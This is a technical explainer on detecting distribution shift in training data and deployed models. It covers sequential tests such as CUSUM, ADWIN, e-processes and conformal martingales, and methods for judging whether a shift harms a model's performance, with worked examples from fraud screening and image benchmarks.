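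The team can instead train a classifier to recognize the sources and count its predictions in each sample. A change in the mixture is a label shift in which the label is the source, so black-box shift detection applies as long as the texts within each source stay the same. Suppose the classifier is right 87% of the time on both A and B. If a is the true share of A, then

predicted share of A = 0.13 + 0.74 × a

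A rise from 50% to 60% in the true share raises the predicted share from 50% to 57.4%. Detecting this rise with 80% power takes about 710 texts per sample, compared with about 385 if every text had a correct source label. Lipton and colleagues estimate the new shares by solving the same equation for the true share. A predicted share of 57.4% gives (0.574 − 0.13) / 0.74 = 60%.

Mansour and Heckel made a related estimate for two language models whose training mixtures were public. They classified 2,048 texts generated by each model and counted the predictions without this correction. The predicted proportions were close to the true ones for most sources, but the classifier assigned some general Common Crawl text to C4, which is a filtered part of Common Crawl. When sources overlap this much, the confusion matrix is closer to non-invertible, and the corrected estimates become noisier.

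The method also depends on a complete list of sources. A classifier trained only on A and B will assign every text from a new source C to one of them, and the correction will produce a false change in their proportions. The team should therefore also run a domain classifier within each predicted source, for example comparing the texts classified as A in the old and new samples. If these differ more than two ordinary samples do, the texts within the source may have changed, or a new source may have entered the mixture.

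## Testing again and again as data arrive

A two-sample test compares two samples once, but a training run or a deployed model keeps receiving new data, so a team will usually want to repeat the test. As with the 20 stretches of a loss curve, 20 independent tests with a threshold of 0.05 have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the data never change. At that threshold, a team that tests once a day can expect about 18 false alarms a year.

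The chance of a false alarm grows more slowly if each test uses all the data collected so far, because successive results are then correlated. Twenty evenly spaced tests raise it to about 25%, and it keeps rising with every further test. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that any test designed for a fixed sample size will eventually raise a false alarm if a team keeps applying it to an endless stream. The Bonferroni correction would require the team to know in advance how many tests it will run.

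### Two kinds of false alarm guarantee

Sequential tests are designed for repeated use, and they come with one of two guarantees about what happens if the data never change:

- A lifetime bound limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, for example to 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.
- An average run length is the expected number of observations before a false alarm. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes the usual aim as the shortest possible delay in detecting a change while keeping this number above a chosen level.

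The daily test with a threshold of 0.05 has an average run length of only 20 days. Even when the average is longer, false alarms can often come early. If a false alarm is equally likely at every step and the average run length is 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one in the first 1,000 steps is 63%.

A lifetime bound is stricter, and it slows detection. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) prove in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* that the delay under such a bound must grow at least with the logarithm of the time before the change, even for a detector that knows both distributions exactly. Detectors with a fixed average run length don't have this problem. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) adds that a detector with a lifetime bound may never detect a real change, so its average delay can be infinite. Researchers instead report a delay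 that the detector does not exceed, with high probability.

Whether to use the average run length or a lifetime bound on false alarms depends on what follows an alarm. The average run length is the natural measure when an engineer checks each alarm, resets the detector and carries on, because an occasional false alarm is then tolerable. A lifetime bound makes more sense if an alarm would stop an expensive training run.

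### CUSUM

E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, in 1954 for industrial quality control. It detects a small, lasting change by adding up deviations that would be unremarkable one at a time. To detect a rise:

1. Estimate the normal level and standard deviation from reference data, and express each new value x as a number of standard deviations above the normal level.
2. Subtract an allowance, k, and add the result to a running sum, S.
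3. If the sum is negative, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold, h.

The running sum is S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k). The reset to zero prevents a long quiet period from building up a large negative sum that would delay detection. A second sum with the signs reversed detects decreases.

Suppose k = 0.5, h = 5, and the sum is at zero when the values 1.4, 0.8, 1.9, 0.4, 1.6, 1.2 and 1.5 arrive. The sum goes to 0.9, 1.2, 2.6, 2.5, 3.6, 4.3 and 5.3, and the last value triggers the alarm. None of the seven values would be significant by itself in a two-sided test at the 0.05 level.

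The allowance determines which shifts the test detects fastest. SigmaXL, a maker of statistical software, recommends setting k to half the shift that the team wants to detect, measured in standard deviations. The table uses a standard approximation for independent values that follow a bell curve:

| k | h | Average run length with no shift | Average delay for a shift of 1 | Average delay for a shift of 0.25 |
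|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 940 | 10 | 142 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 340 | 8 | 77 |
| 0.125 | 12.9 | 940 | 15 | 82 |

Lowering h from 5 to 4 speeds up detection but makes false alarms nearly three times as frequent. Lowering k while raising h enough to keep the false alarm rate constant makes the test detect small shifts faster and large ones more slowly.

The last column also shows the effect of misestimating the normal level. If the estimate is 0.25 standard deviations too low, ordinary data look like a small upward shift. With the settings in the first row, a false alarm then comes after 142 observations on average instead of 940. An estimate from 16 reference values is typically off by about that much. Serial dependence between values also makes false alarms more frequent.

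CUSUM has a strong theoretical justification. If values follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 before the shift and on 1 after it, then x − 0.5 is the logarithm of the ratio of x's probability after the shift to its probability before. CUSUM with k = 0.5 adds up these log ratios as evidence for a shift of one standard deviation. *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) notes that for such sums, a threshold of log β guarantees an average run length of at least β. Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay when the average run length is large, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of his work. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) reports that Moustakides later proved CUSUM exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion. But these results assume that the analyst knows the distribution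 both before and after the change, and a team watching for unexpected faults does not know both.

### Page–Hinkley and ADWIN

The Page–Hinkley test is a version of CUSUM that doesn't need a known normal level, because it compares each value with the average of all values so far:

1. Update the running average with the new value.
2. Subtract the running average and a small allowance, δ, from the new value, and add the result to a running sum.
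3. Record the lowest point the sum has reached.
4. Raise an alarm when the sum has risen more than λ above that point.

Measuring from the lowest point has the same effect as resetting the sum to zero, so δ and λ correspond to k and h. However, they are in the data's units, so a value that suits one stream may be far too low for another. The running average also moves toward the new level after a shift, which shrinks later deviations. If the level changes after 100 observations, the average will be halfway to the new level after another 100, and deviations from it will be half as large as they were just after the change.

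ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent values that grows while the data look stable. After each new value, it tries different ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part. If the means of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it raises an alarm and drops the older part. The user sets a confidence level but doesn't have to choose a window length or a size of shift. ADWIN can detect a sudden large shift after a few values, but it needs a longer newer part to detect a small one. It limits the chance of a false alarm within a single window, but Farran notes that this limit doesn't extend to the whole stream, because the comparisons keep accumulating.

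### An e-process as a bet

An e-process provides a lifetime bound. It is the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and each round has four steps:

1. Draw one example from the reference data and one from the new data, and show them to a domain classifier in random order.
2. The classifier guesses which example is new, and the gambler stakes 20% of the current wealth on the guess at even odds.
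3. Reveal the answer. A correct guess multiplies the wealth by 1.2, and a wrong guess multiplies it by 0.8.
4. Train the classifier on the pair, then start the next round.

If nothing has changed, the two examples are equally likely to come in either order, so no classifier can predict the order better than chance. The expected wealth after each round is then 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1 times the wealth before it, so the bets are fair.

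By Ville's inequality, a gambler who makes only fair bets, starts with 1 and never goes into debt has at most probability α of ever reaching 1/α. For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. A gambler who stops on reaching 20 still has an expected final wealth of at most 1, because no stopping rule can turn fair bets into an expected profit. If the gambler reached 20 more than one time in 20, the expected wealth would exceed 1. The team can therefore check the wealth after every guess and stop whenever it likes.

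Now suppose the data have changed and the classifier is right 60% of the time. The logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020 per guess

Since ln 20 is about 3.0, the wealth takes about 150 guesses to reach 20 at this average rate. The actual number varies widely by chance, and the probability of reaching 20 within 150 guesses is about 60%. A conventional test planned for exactly 150 guesses would have nearly 80% power. The sequential test has less power because it allows us to check the result after every guess.

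The best constant stake depends on how often the classifier is right. For a classifier that is right 60% of the time, it is 20%. But if the classifier is right only 55% of the time, a 20% stake makes the average growth slightly negative, and the wealth will usually shrink even though the data have changed. With a 10% stake, the wealth would reach 20 after about 600 guesses. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing*, adjust the stake after every round according to past results instead of fixing it in advance. The stake starts at zero and never exceeds half the wealth.

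They also let the stake depend on the classifier's confidence, which helps when changes are rare. When 1% of a Spanish dataset turns Portuguese, even a perfect classifier is right only 50.5% of the time. With the best constant stake, the test needs about 60,000 pairs to detect the change. If the gambler bets half the wealth when one sequence is Portuguese and nothing otherwise, the test needs about 740.

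Podkopaev and Ramdas compared their classifier-based test with a sequential version of MMD on 802 photographs of faces, where the faces in the two samples showed different emotions. Both tests eventually detected the difference in all 200 random orderings, but the classifier-based test needed fewer photographs.

### Why the classifier may learn only from past pairs

The classifier must guess before it trains on the pair. Otherwise, it could memorize which example was new and guess correctly, and the wealth would grow by 20% per round even if the two distributions were identical. The gambler must also choose the stake before seeing the answer.

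The team can change the classifier's architecture or learning rate partway through, as long as each decision depends only on earlier pairs. A poor classifier lowers the test's power but doesn't raise the false alarm rate. The team also doesn't need a separate test set, because each pair is used first for testing and then for training.

A team can also break the rule, less obviously, if it runs out of reference examples and reuses old ones, because the classifier may recognize them from training and conclude that the other example is new. Each round therefore needs a fresh reference example. This is easy if the reference is also a stream, for example when a team compares two data suppliers every day. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that their test also stays valid if the data drift over time, which in this example means that both suppliers change in the same way.

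A team that expects a particular change can bet on that change instead of training a classifier. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (Choi, 2026) gives the example of a recalibrated instrument. The team writes down a corrected prediction in advance. After each outcome, it multiplies its wealth by the probability of that outcome under the corrected prediction, divided by the probability under the original one. The method is designed to ignore covariate shift, because it compares only predictions of the outcome for a given input. Choi warns that growing wealth doesn't prove that the expected cause is the real one, since a different change can favour the same correction.

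### Conformal test martingales

A conformal test martingale needs no separate reference sample. It gives each new example a score, such as a model's loss on it, and finds the score's rank among all the scores so far. If the examples are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely. With a small random adjustment, the rank becomes a p-value that is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the earlier ones. The gambler bets that future p-values will be uneven, for example that high ones will be more common. ("Martingale" is the mathematical name for wealth in a fair game.)

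The weakness is that data from after a change join the sample used to rank later data. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) gives a formula that splits each rank into pre-change and post-change parts. Suppose 200 scores arrive before a change, and every score after it is higher than all 200. The first new score ranks at the top. By the 200th new score, half the comparison sample is new, and the p-value can fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1. By the 1,800th, it can fall anywhere between 0.1 and 1, which is hard to distinguish from no change. If the gambler hasn't reached the threshold by then, it probably never will.

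If the shift is present from the first observation, the p-values stay uniform. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) showed this in simulations. Even when the shift came a little later, the test detected it in only a small fraction of runs, although it cut the classifier's accuracy by more than 10%.

If labels are available, the ranks can help identify the kind of shift. *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) ranks each example only against earlier ones with the same label, which reveals a change in what examples of that label look like. A separate bet on the labels reveals label shift. Multiplying the wealth from the two bets gives the total evidence, and comparing them shows how much came from each.

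### PITMonitor

Farran's PITMonitor applies conformal ranks to a model that predicts a whole probability distribution. If a model predicts tomorrow's temperature as a bell curve and the actual temperature falls at the 90th percentile of that curve, the probability integral transform (PIT) is 0.9. If the model's probabilities are right, its PITs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. PITMonitor tests for any change in the PITs' distribution, so a model that has always been slightly overconfident does not trigger an alarm.

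The method ranks each probability integral transform (PIT) value against the earlier ones and bets using a histogram of past p-values. Because a change could come at any time, it divides its starting wealth among bets that begin at every possible step.

Farran tested it on 10,000 simulated streams for each of three kinds of change. Each stream had 2,500 observations before the change and 2,500 after it. The table compares it with two of the seven other detectors, which used their library's default settings. Delays are averages over the streams where the detector had not already raised a false alarm:

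| Detector | Streams with a false alarm | Delay, abrupt change | Delay, gradual change | Delay, local change that expands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| Page–Hinkley | 99.6% | 1 | 6 | 70 |

The local change affected only some regions of the input space at first and expanded in steps. It distorted few PITs early on, so on average PITMonitor raised an alarm only after the last expansion. Its estimate of when the change began was also off by about 1,800 observations, compared with one or two for the abrupt change.

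ADWIN raised fewer false alarms here and detected changes faster every time, but PITMonitor's bound on false alarms still holds after the 2,500 observations. If ADWIN's false alarms continued at the rate in the table, about 60% of streams would have one within 250,000 observations. PITMonitor can also detect a change in the model's confidence that leaves the size of its errors the same. Page–Hinkley's result is probably due to unsuitable default settings rather than the method itself. If the allowance is tiny compared with the noise, the sum behaves like a random walk and eventually crosses any threshold.

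Farran acknowledges that PITMonitor also raises an alarm when the model's probabilities improve, and that it may miss a change after a long stable period. It also needs the true outcome for every prediction, and outcomes often arrive late or not at all. All the test streams came from one synthetic benchmark and one trained model, so detection delays may be quite different with other data or models.

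### Predictive rank martingales

Ranking every new score against a fixed reference sample avoids contamination, but reusing the sample makes the ranks dependent. Suppose four reference scores divide the number line into five gaps. The first new score is equally likely to land in any gap. If it lands in the top one, that gap is probably wide, so the next score is more likely to land there too, even though the distribution hasn't changed. A gambler who treated the ranks as independent would profit from this dependence and raise too many false alarms.

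Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, work out the exact odds. With n reference scores, the probability that the t-th new score lands in a particular gap is

(1 + number of earlier new scores in that gap) / (n + t)

In the example, the second score has a 2/6 chance of landing in the top gap again and a 1/6 chance of landing in each of the other gaps. Bets at these odds are fair, so Ville's inequality bounds the chance of ever raising a false alarm, for any distribution and any reference size.

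An earlier method from 2026, the conditional conformal test martingale by Shaer and colleagues, also uses a fixed reference. It reduces the winnings from every bet to account for uncertainty in the reference sample. At a confidence level of 95%, the average rank must therefore differ from 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, by more than 0.30 with 20 reference scores, or 0.04 with 1,000, for the test to detect a shift.

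Kuang and Xia compared the methods on CIFAR-10 images with severe artificial corruption. The score was a network's uncertainty about each image's class. The table shows how many corrupted images each method needed to detect the change in 80% of 150 trials:

| Clean reference images | Predictive rank martingale | Standard conformal martingale | Conditional conformal martingale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 176 | Not within 5,000 |
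| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

The advantage is smaller when the reference set is large. In nine simulations with 1,000 reference scores, the new method needed 10% to 23% fewer observations than the conditional one.

The version in the table bets on whether new scores tend to be higher or lower than the reference, so it misses symmetric changes. Both it and the two older methods had almost no power when the scores became more spread out around the same centre. A second version, which bets on how far scores lie from the middle, detected nearly all such changes within 1,000 observations. The team can run both versions and average their wealth, since an average of fair bets is also fair. On the corrupted images, the average needed 26 to 40 observations instead of 20 to 28.

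Even with a fixed reference, the gambler's expected profit shrinks as new scores accumulate, because the formula for the odds counts the earlier ones. With 1,000 reference scores and a shift from the start, the expected profit is half its original size by the 1,000th new score. Kuang and Xia also prove that a small reference limits the power of any method that controls false alarms for all distributions. With 20 reference scores from a bell curve and a shift of half a standard deviation, no such method can detect the change more than 72% of the time, however long it runs, because the new scores provide information only about the new distribution.

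### Shifts after a long quiet period

Gamblers who make fair bets on pure chance tend to lose money, even though their expected wealth stays at 1, because a few lucky ones hold most of the wealth. In the classifier game with a 20% stake, the logarithm of the wealth falls by about 0.020 per guess on average before any shift. If the classifier starts to be right 60% of the time after 4,000 guesses, the wealth would take about 4,200 more guesses to reach 20.

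Liu and colleagues reduce this delay by dividing the starting wealth among many gamblers, each of whom starts betting at a different step. The gambler who starts just after the shift has lost nothing on earlier bets. That gambler's share of the starting wealth is tiny, about 2.5 millionths for a start at step 4,001, so it has to grow by a factor of about 8 million for the total to reach 20. But wealth grows exponentially, so the same classifier would achieve this in about 790 guesses.

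They tested the idea on a fixed reference with the same tax as the conditional conformal method. In simulations of one shift, the older method's median delay grew from 24 observations when the shift was immediate to 216 when it came after 4,000 normal observations. On corrupted photographs that followed 8,000 clean ones, the new method had a median delay of 51 and the older one 245. The gamblers still bet on the average rank, so they would also miss a symmetric change. Long runs are also computationally demanding, because a stream ten times longer needs about a hundred times as much memory. Neither this study nor Kuang and Xia's compared the two methods, but theory suggests that this one is better for late shifts.

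A team can use a simpler method if it is willing to bound the average run length (the average number of observations before a false alarm) instead of the probability of ever raising a false alarm. The method in *E-detectors* (2022) can give each new gambler a full unit of wealth instead of a share. Raising an alarm when the gamblers' total wealth reaches 1,000 then guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000 observations. Even without a shift, the total will eventually reach any threshold by chance, but a late shift takes no more evidence to detect than an early one.

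### Monitoring a training run

None of these methods works directly on the training loss, because the loss should fall as the model learns, and a test for constancy will detect that fall. In the Spanish example, learning lowered the loss by 0.028 nats per thousand steps, and the batch loss had a standard deviation of about 0.016 nats. A CUSUM for falls, with k = 0.5 and h = 5, would raise an alarm after fewer than 200 steps on average even if the data never changed. A conformal test martingale would also grow as the model learns, since each new loss tends to rank below the earlier ones. Testing only for rises would avoid these alarms, but learning could then offset the rise caused by a real shift.

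The inputs don't depend on the weights, so their distribution should stay constant while the mixture does. Suppose one sequence in a thousand, instead of one in a hundred, starts to come from the Portuguese website. The language identifier then flags about two sequences per batch of 1,024 instead of one. If the counts follow the usual distribution for rare independent events, known as the Poisson distribution, the CUSUM for this change is

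S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + 0.69 × number flagged − 1)

A threshold of ln 100,000, or about 11.5, gives an average run length of at least 100,000 steps. The sum drifts down by 0.31 per batch before the change and up by 0.39 after it, so detection takes about 30 batches. Comparing mean losses would have required windows of 17,600 steps. If flagged sequences arrive in bundles, such as several pages from one site, false alarms will be more frequent than calculated.

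To detect changes that don't show up in simple counts, the team can score new sequences with a frozen checkpoint, whose weights stay fixed. Its losses should keep the same distribution as long as the data do, so they can go into a CUSUM or a rank test. As in a crossed comparison, the checkpoint must not have trained on any of the scored sequences, so this method can't be used on a second pass over the same data. Scoring a sequence takes roughly a third of the computation of training on it, so scoring a tenth of each batch would add about 3% to the run's computation.

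The data also have to arrive in random order. If the loader reads one website after another, the scores are not exchangeable, and a rank test will eventually raise an alarm. In the Marin run, a faulty shuffle changed the batches partway through a stage, and such an alarm might have pointed to the data much sooner.

After a planned change of mixture, the team needs a new reference sample and a new test. Each new test can raise a false alarm. If the team expects ten stages and wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, it can allow 0.5% per stage, which raises the required wealth from 20 to 200. A classifier that is right 60% of the time would then need about 260 guesses instead of 150.

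## Detectable shifts and harmful shifts

A test can raise an alarm over a change that makes no practical difference. Suppose a bank uses a model to screen 10 million card payments a month for fraud, and the share of payments made by phone rises from 20.0% to 20.1%. The z-test from the code example gives

z = 0.001 / √(0.2005 × 0.7995 × 2/10,000,000) ≈ 5.6

The p-value is about 2 in 100 million, so if the payments are independent, chance is not a plausible explanation for the change. But the change is small, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.065 to 0.135 percentage points.

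Such a small change can do only limited harm. If phone payments and other payments each stay the same as before, the model's error rate changes by 0.001 times the difference between its error rates on the two groups. Even if the model was wrong about every phone payment and right about all the others, its error rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points.

A change can also do serious harm without being detected. Suppose the model used to catch 9,000 of the 10,000 fraudulent payments each month. A new scam then adds 1,000 more, and the model catches none because they closely imitate the victims' normal spending. The bank now misses 2,000 frauds a month instead of 1,000. The scam affects only one payment in 10,000 and leaves the distribution of inputs practically unchanged, so a test on the inputs would not detect it.

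Rabanser and colleagues found a clear but harmless shift in COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects from many angles. They took the old sample from angles of 0° to 175° and the new one from angles of 180° to 355°. Their tests detected the difference, and correctly detected no shift when the angles were mixed at random. The shift did not reduce the classifier's accuracy, so there was no reason to retrain it.

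To judge whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling only the examples that a domain classifier most confidently assigns to the new sample. If the deployed model does badly on them, the shift may be harmful. In their experiments, this meant labelling only 0.1% to 1% of the examples. However, the most unusual examples may be much harder than typical ones, so the check can exaggerate the harm. It would also miss the new scam in the bank example, because those payments look normal.

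### When to raise an alarm

Some engineers prefer to set a threshold on the size of a change rather than on its p-value. The data validation system that Breck and co-authors at Google described in 2019 takes this approach. The bank, for example, might raise an alarm if any category's share changes by more than one percentage point. The rise in phone payments would not trigger this alarm, however many payments the bank had.

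A threshold on size needs a sensible unit. Banks often use the population stability index (PSI), which adds up the following over all categories:

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that a PSI above 0.2 typically counts as a significant shift, but notes that such thresholds have no theoretical basis or known error rates. The rise in phone payments has a PSI of about 0.000006. To reach 0.2, the share of phone payments would have to grow from 20% to just over 40%, and few banks would want a shift to get that large before they detected it.

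A threshold on size also does not account for sampling noise. With 100 payments in each sample, the observed share of phone payments would differ between samples by more than one percentage point about 80% of the time even if nothing had changed. The bank can avoid these false alarms by raising an alarm only when the whole confidence interval for the change lies beyond the threshold.

Other researchers prefer to test the model's performance, since that is what the team cares about. This requires true labels, which often come late. Solozobov notes that banks learn which card payments were fraudulent when customers report them days or weeks later, and that medical outcomes may take months or years.

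The delay is the main argument for testing inputs. Suppose a faulty software update erases the merchant's name from 2% of payments. A test on the inputs can detect this within minutes, and an engineer can fix it before anyone knows whether it caused more fraud. The table shows how each approach would handle the bank's three changes:

| Approach | Phone payments rise by 0.1 points | New scam | Missing merchant names |
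|---|---|---|---|
| p-value on inputs | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm within minutes |
| One-point threshold on inputs | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm within minutes |
| Share of fraud missed, with a five-point tolerance | No alarm | Alarm after customers report the fraud | Alarm only if the model misses much more fraud, and only after reports arrive |

The choice of performance measure matters as much as the choice of approach. The scam raises the share of fraud that the model misses from 10% to 18%, but it raises the error rate over all payments by only 0.01 percentage points. A bank that monitored overall accuracy with a tolerance of one percentage point would miss the scam.

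### Testing whether the model makes more errors

Podkopaev and Ramdas give a formal version of the performance test in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. The risk is the model's expected loss, for example its error rate. A shift is harmful if

risk on new data > risk on old data + tolerance

The test has three steps:

1. Use labelled held-out data to calculate an upper confidence bound on the old risk.
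2. After each new label arrives, update a lower confidence bound on the new risk. These lower bounds form a confidence sequence, which means that, with high probability, all of them are correct at once.
3. Raise an alarm if the lower bound on the new risk exceeds the upper bound on the old risk plus the tolerance.

If each set of bounds has a 2.5% chance of failing, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The guarantee holds for any kind of shift, but the loss must have a fixed upper limit. Error rates have such a limit, but the usual language model loss does not.

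One of their simulations shows why a label shift need not be harmful. It has two overlapping classes, and 25% of the old examples belong to class 1. The best classifier for these data is wrong about 33% of class 1 and 6% of class 0, so

error rate ≈ 0.061 + 0.265 × share of class 1

The model's error rate is 12.7% on the old data. It rises to 26% if class 1 grows to 75% of the data, but falls to 8.7% if class 1 shrinks to 10%. A test on the inputs could detect either change, although the second improves performance.

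The simulation also shows that controlling false alarms can mean missing harmful shifts. With a tolerance of five points, a shift is harmful once class 1 exceeds 44% of the data. But estimating the old error rate from 1,000 held-out examples leaves a margin of about 2.5 points, so the lower bound on the new error rate has to exceed about 20.2% to trigger an alarm. If class 1 makes up half the data, the error rate is 19.3%, which is harmful but will usually not trigger an alarm, however many new labels arrive. The team would need more labelled old data to detect this shift reliably.

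Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested a network trained on clean MNIST digits, with a tolerance of ten points. Of the corruptions they show, only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful. To a person this is arguably the mildest of them, so how severe a change looks can be a poor guide to whether it will harm a network. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, they added fog to the images and used a classifier that gave a set of possible labels for each image. Only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently made the sets miss the true label more often than the tolerance allowed.

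If the new data keep changing, the test uses the average risk since monitoring began, which can delay an alarm. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% for 10,000 examples and 30% from then on. With a tolerance of five points, the shift is not harmful by the test's definition until the average passes 15%, which takes another 3,333 examples. For a related method, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay depends inversely on how much the shift raises the loss.

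### Classifiers trained to disagree

Several methods try to estimate harm without new labels. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2023) introduced Detectron, which trains new classifiers to agree with the deployed model on old data and disagree with it on new data. Many classifiers that do equally well on the old data can give different answers on unfamiliar examples, but their answers can differ little on examples that resemble the old ones.

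The method works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the old labelled data, with a small extra reward for contradicting the deployed model on the new examples.
2. Set aside the new examples on which it disagrees, and train another classifier on the rest. Continue until there are five classifiers or no examples left.
3. Calculate the share of new examples on which any of the classifiers disagreed.
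4. Repeat the procedure on 100 random samples of old data, each the same size as the new sample. Report a harmful shift if the new sample's share is higher than 95% of these.

With N classes, the loss that encourages disagreement on a new example is

−1/(N − 1) × (sum of ln p_c over every class c except the deployed model's answer)

where p_c is the probability the new classifier gives to class c. For m new examples, this loss has a weight of 1/(m + 1). Disagreeing on all of them then counts for less than getting one more old example right, so the classifier has little incentive to sacrifice accuracy on the old data.

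Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on three real shifts. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of images collected in a slightly different way from CIFAR-10. Camelyon17 has tissue images from several hospitals, and the heart disease data come from health systems in several countries. The table shows how often three methods detected the shift with 10 and with 50 new examples. The version of Detectron shown compares how undecided the classifiers are rather than how often they disagree:

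| Method | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron | 35%, 92% | 97%, 100% | 45%, 100% |
| Black-box shift detection | 7%, 12% | 16%, 87% | 13%, 46% |
| Domain classifier | 3%, 4% | 11%, 59% | 15%, 98% |

These results are impressive for so few examples. But all three shifts substantially reduced the deployed model's performance, so the experiments do not show whether Detectron also flags harmless shifts.

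Detectron assumes that disagreement indicates harm. Disagreement shows that the old data do not determine the right answer, but the deployed model may still have it right. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, illustrate this with a model that classifies every point correctly both before and after the data shift. In the new region, another boundary that fits the old data equally well could give different answers, so Detectron would raise a false alarm. Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledge that Detectron may also miss a harmful shift if the type of model is too simple to express the disagreement.

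Amoukou and colleagues also compared Detectron with their own method on health survey data. With at least 2,000 new examples, Detectron found 96% to 98% of the harmful shifts, but about 60% of its alarms were false. Their method found 40% to 74% of the harmful shifts, and at most 4% of its alarms were false. However, Detectron raised 1,126 alarms in 1,700 trials on samples of 100 examples with no shift, where a test with a 5% false alarm rate should raise about 85. Harmless shifts cannot explain this excess, so something in the set-up may have broken Detectron's calibration and made the comparison unfair.

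### Predicting where the model will be wrong

Amoukou and colleagues' method trains a second model to predict the first model's errors. The predictions can be rough, because they only have to separate large errors from the rest. The method uses labelled old data to choose two cut-offs, one for what counts as a large error and one for how high the predicted error must be to flag an example. It looks for cut-offs that catch as many large errors as possible while keeping false flags below a fifth of all flags.

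Suppose 20% of the old examples have large errors. The second model flags 15% of the old examples, 12 percentage points correctly and 3 falsely. It then flags 26% of the new examples. If false flags still account for at most 3 points, at least 23% of the new examples have large errors. The strict version of the test compares this 23% with the original 20%. A more powerful version compares it with the 12% of old examples that the second model correctly flagged. Both versions allow a margin for sampling noise and use a confidence sequence, so the team can check them continuously.

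The method assumes that false flags do not become more common. If they rose from 3 to 14 points in the example, the flagged share would be 26% even though correct flags had stayed at 12%, and the more powerful version would raise a false alarm. Amoukou and colleagues found that the assumption held in only about half of their experiments, although the increase in false flags was often less than one percentage point. They could check this because they had the true labels, which a team using the method would not have.

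In their largest experiment, they trained models on data that lacked most examples of a certain kind, then gradually brought those examples back. The second model explained at most about a quarter of the variation in errors, but the method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler test that compared average predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. A shift counted as harmful here if the same test would have raised an alarm with the true errors. The 83% therefore measures how well predicted errors can replace true ones, and excludes harm that both versions would miss.

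A second experiment used a more direct definition of harm, a rise in the model's error rate. Amoukou and colleagues trained a model for each US state on 2014 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and years. Only 1.9% of the method's alarms were false, so an alarm is good evidence of harm. But the method detected only 48% of the harmful shifts, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a shift is harmless.

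### Why labels are sometimes necessary

No method can detect every concept shift without new labels. For example, the bank's payments next month could be identical in two scenarios, except that in one of them 1,000 of the payments that look normal are fraudulent. A method that uses only old labelled data and new inputs receives the same information in both scenarios, so it must raise an alarm with the same probability. If its false alarm rate in the harmless scenario is 5%, its power in the harmful one is also 5%.

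Solozobov's experiments are consistent with this. They used about 590,000 card transactions with artificial shifts, and no new labels were available for 30 to 180 days. A combination of indicators detected every shift that changed the inputs but missed a concept shift that left the inputs unchanged. In fraud detection, such shifts can be deliberate because criminals try to make their payments look legitimate.

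A label shift such as the pneumonia outbreak also changes the inputs, so unlabelled data can reveal it. Ginsberg and colleagues say that unlabelled data can reveal only covariate shift, which is too strong if they mean detection.

A model's average confidence also can't reveal a drop in accuracy when the meaning of the labels changes but the inputs stay the same. If its probabilities are accurate, a model that is 90% confident on average should be right about 90% of the time. After such a change, it will still be 90% confident, however often it is wrong.

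### Weighted conformal monitoring

If labels arrive, a team may want to know whether a change in performance comes from new inputs or from a new relation between inputs and labels. *WATCH* (2025) monitors deployed models with weighted conformal test martingales. An ordinary conformal test martingale weights all earlier scores equally when it ranks a new one. A weighted version gives more weight to earlier examples that resemble the current inputs, so the ranks stay uniformly distributed under an expected covariate shift.

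Suppose 80% of the bank's earlier payments were in shops and 20% were online, and the model's loss is higher on every online payment than on any shop payment. If online payments grow to 50%, half of the new losses will rank in the top fifth, and an ordinary conformal martingale will raise an alarm. To correct for the new mix, the bank gives each earlier shop payment a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each earlier online payment a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Online payments then carry half the total weight, so half of the new losses rank in the top half, as expected if only the mix has changed. If the ranks are still uneven after weighting, the losses have changed within a payment type, which suggests concept shift.

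The result depends on having the right weights. A bank can calculate them by counting shop and online payments, but for images or text the weights have to be estimated, and errors in the estimates could themselves make the ranks uneven. The weights also cannot correct for a type of payment that has never occurred before.

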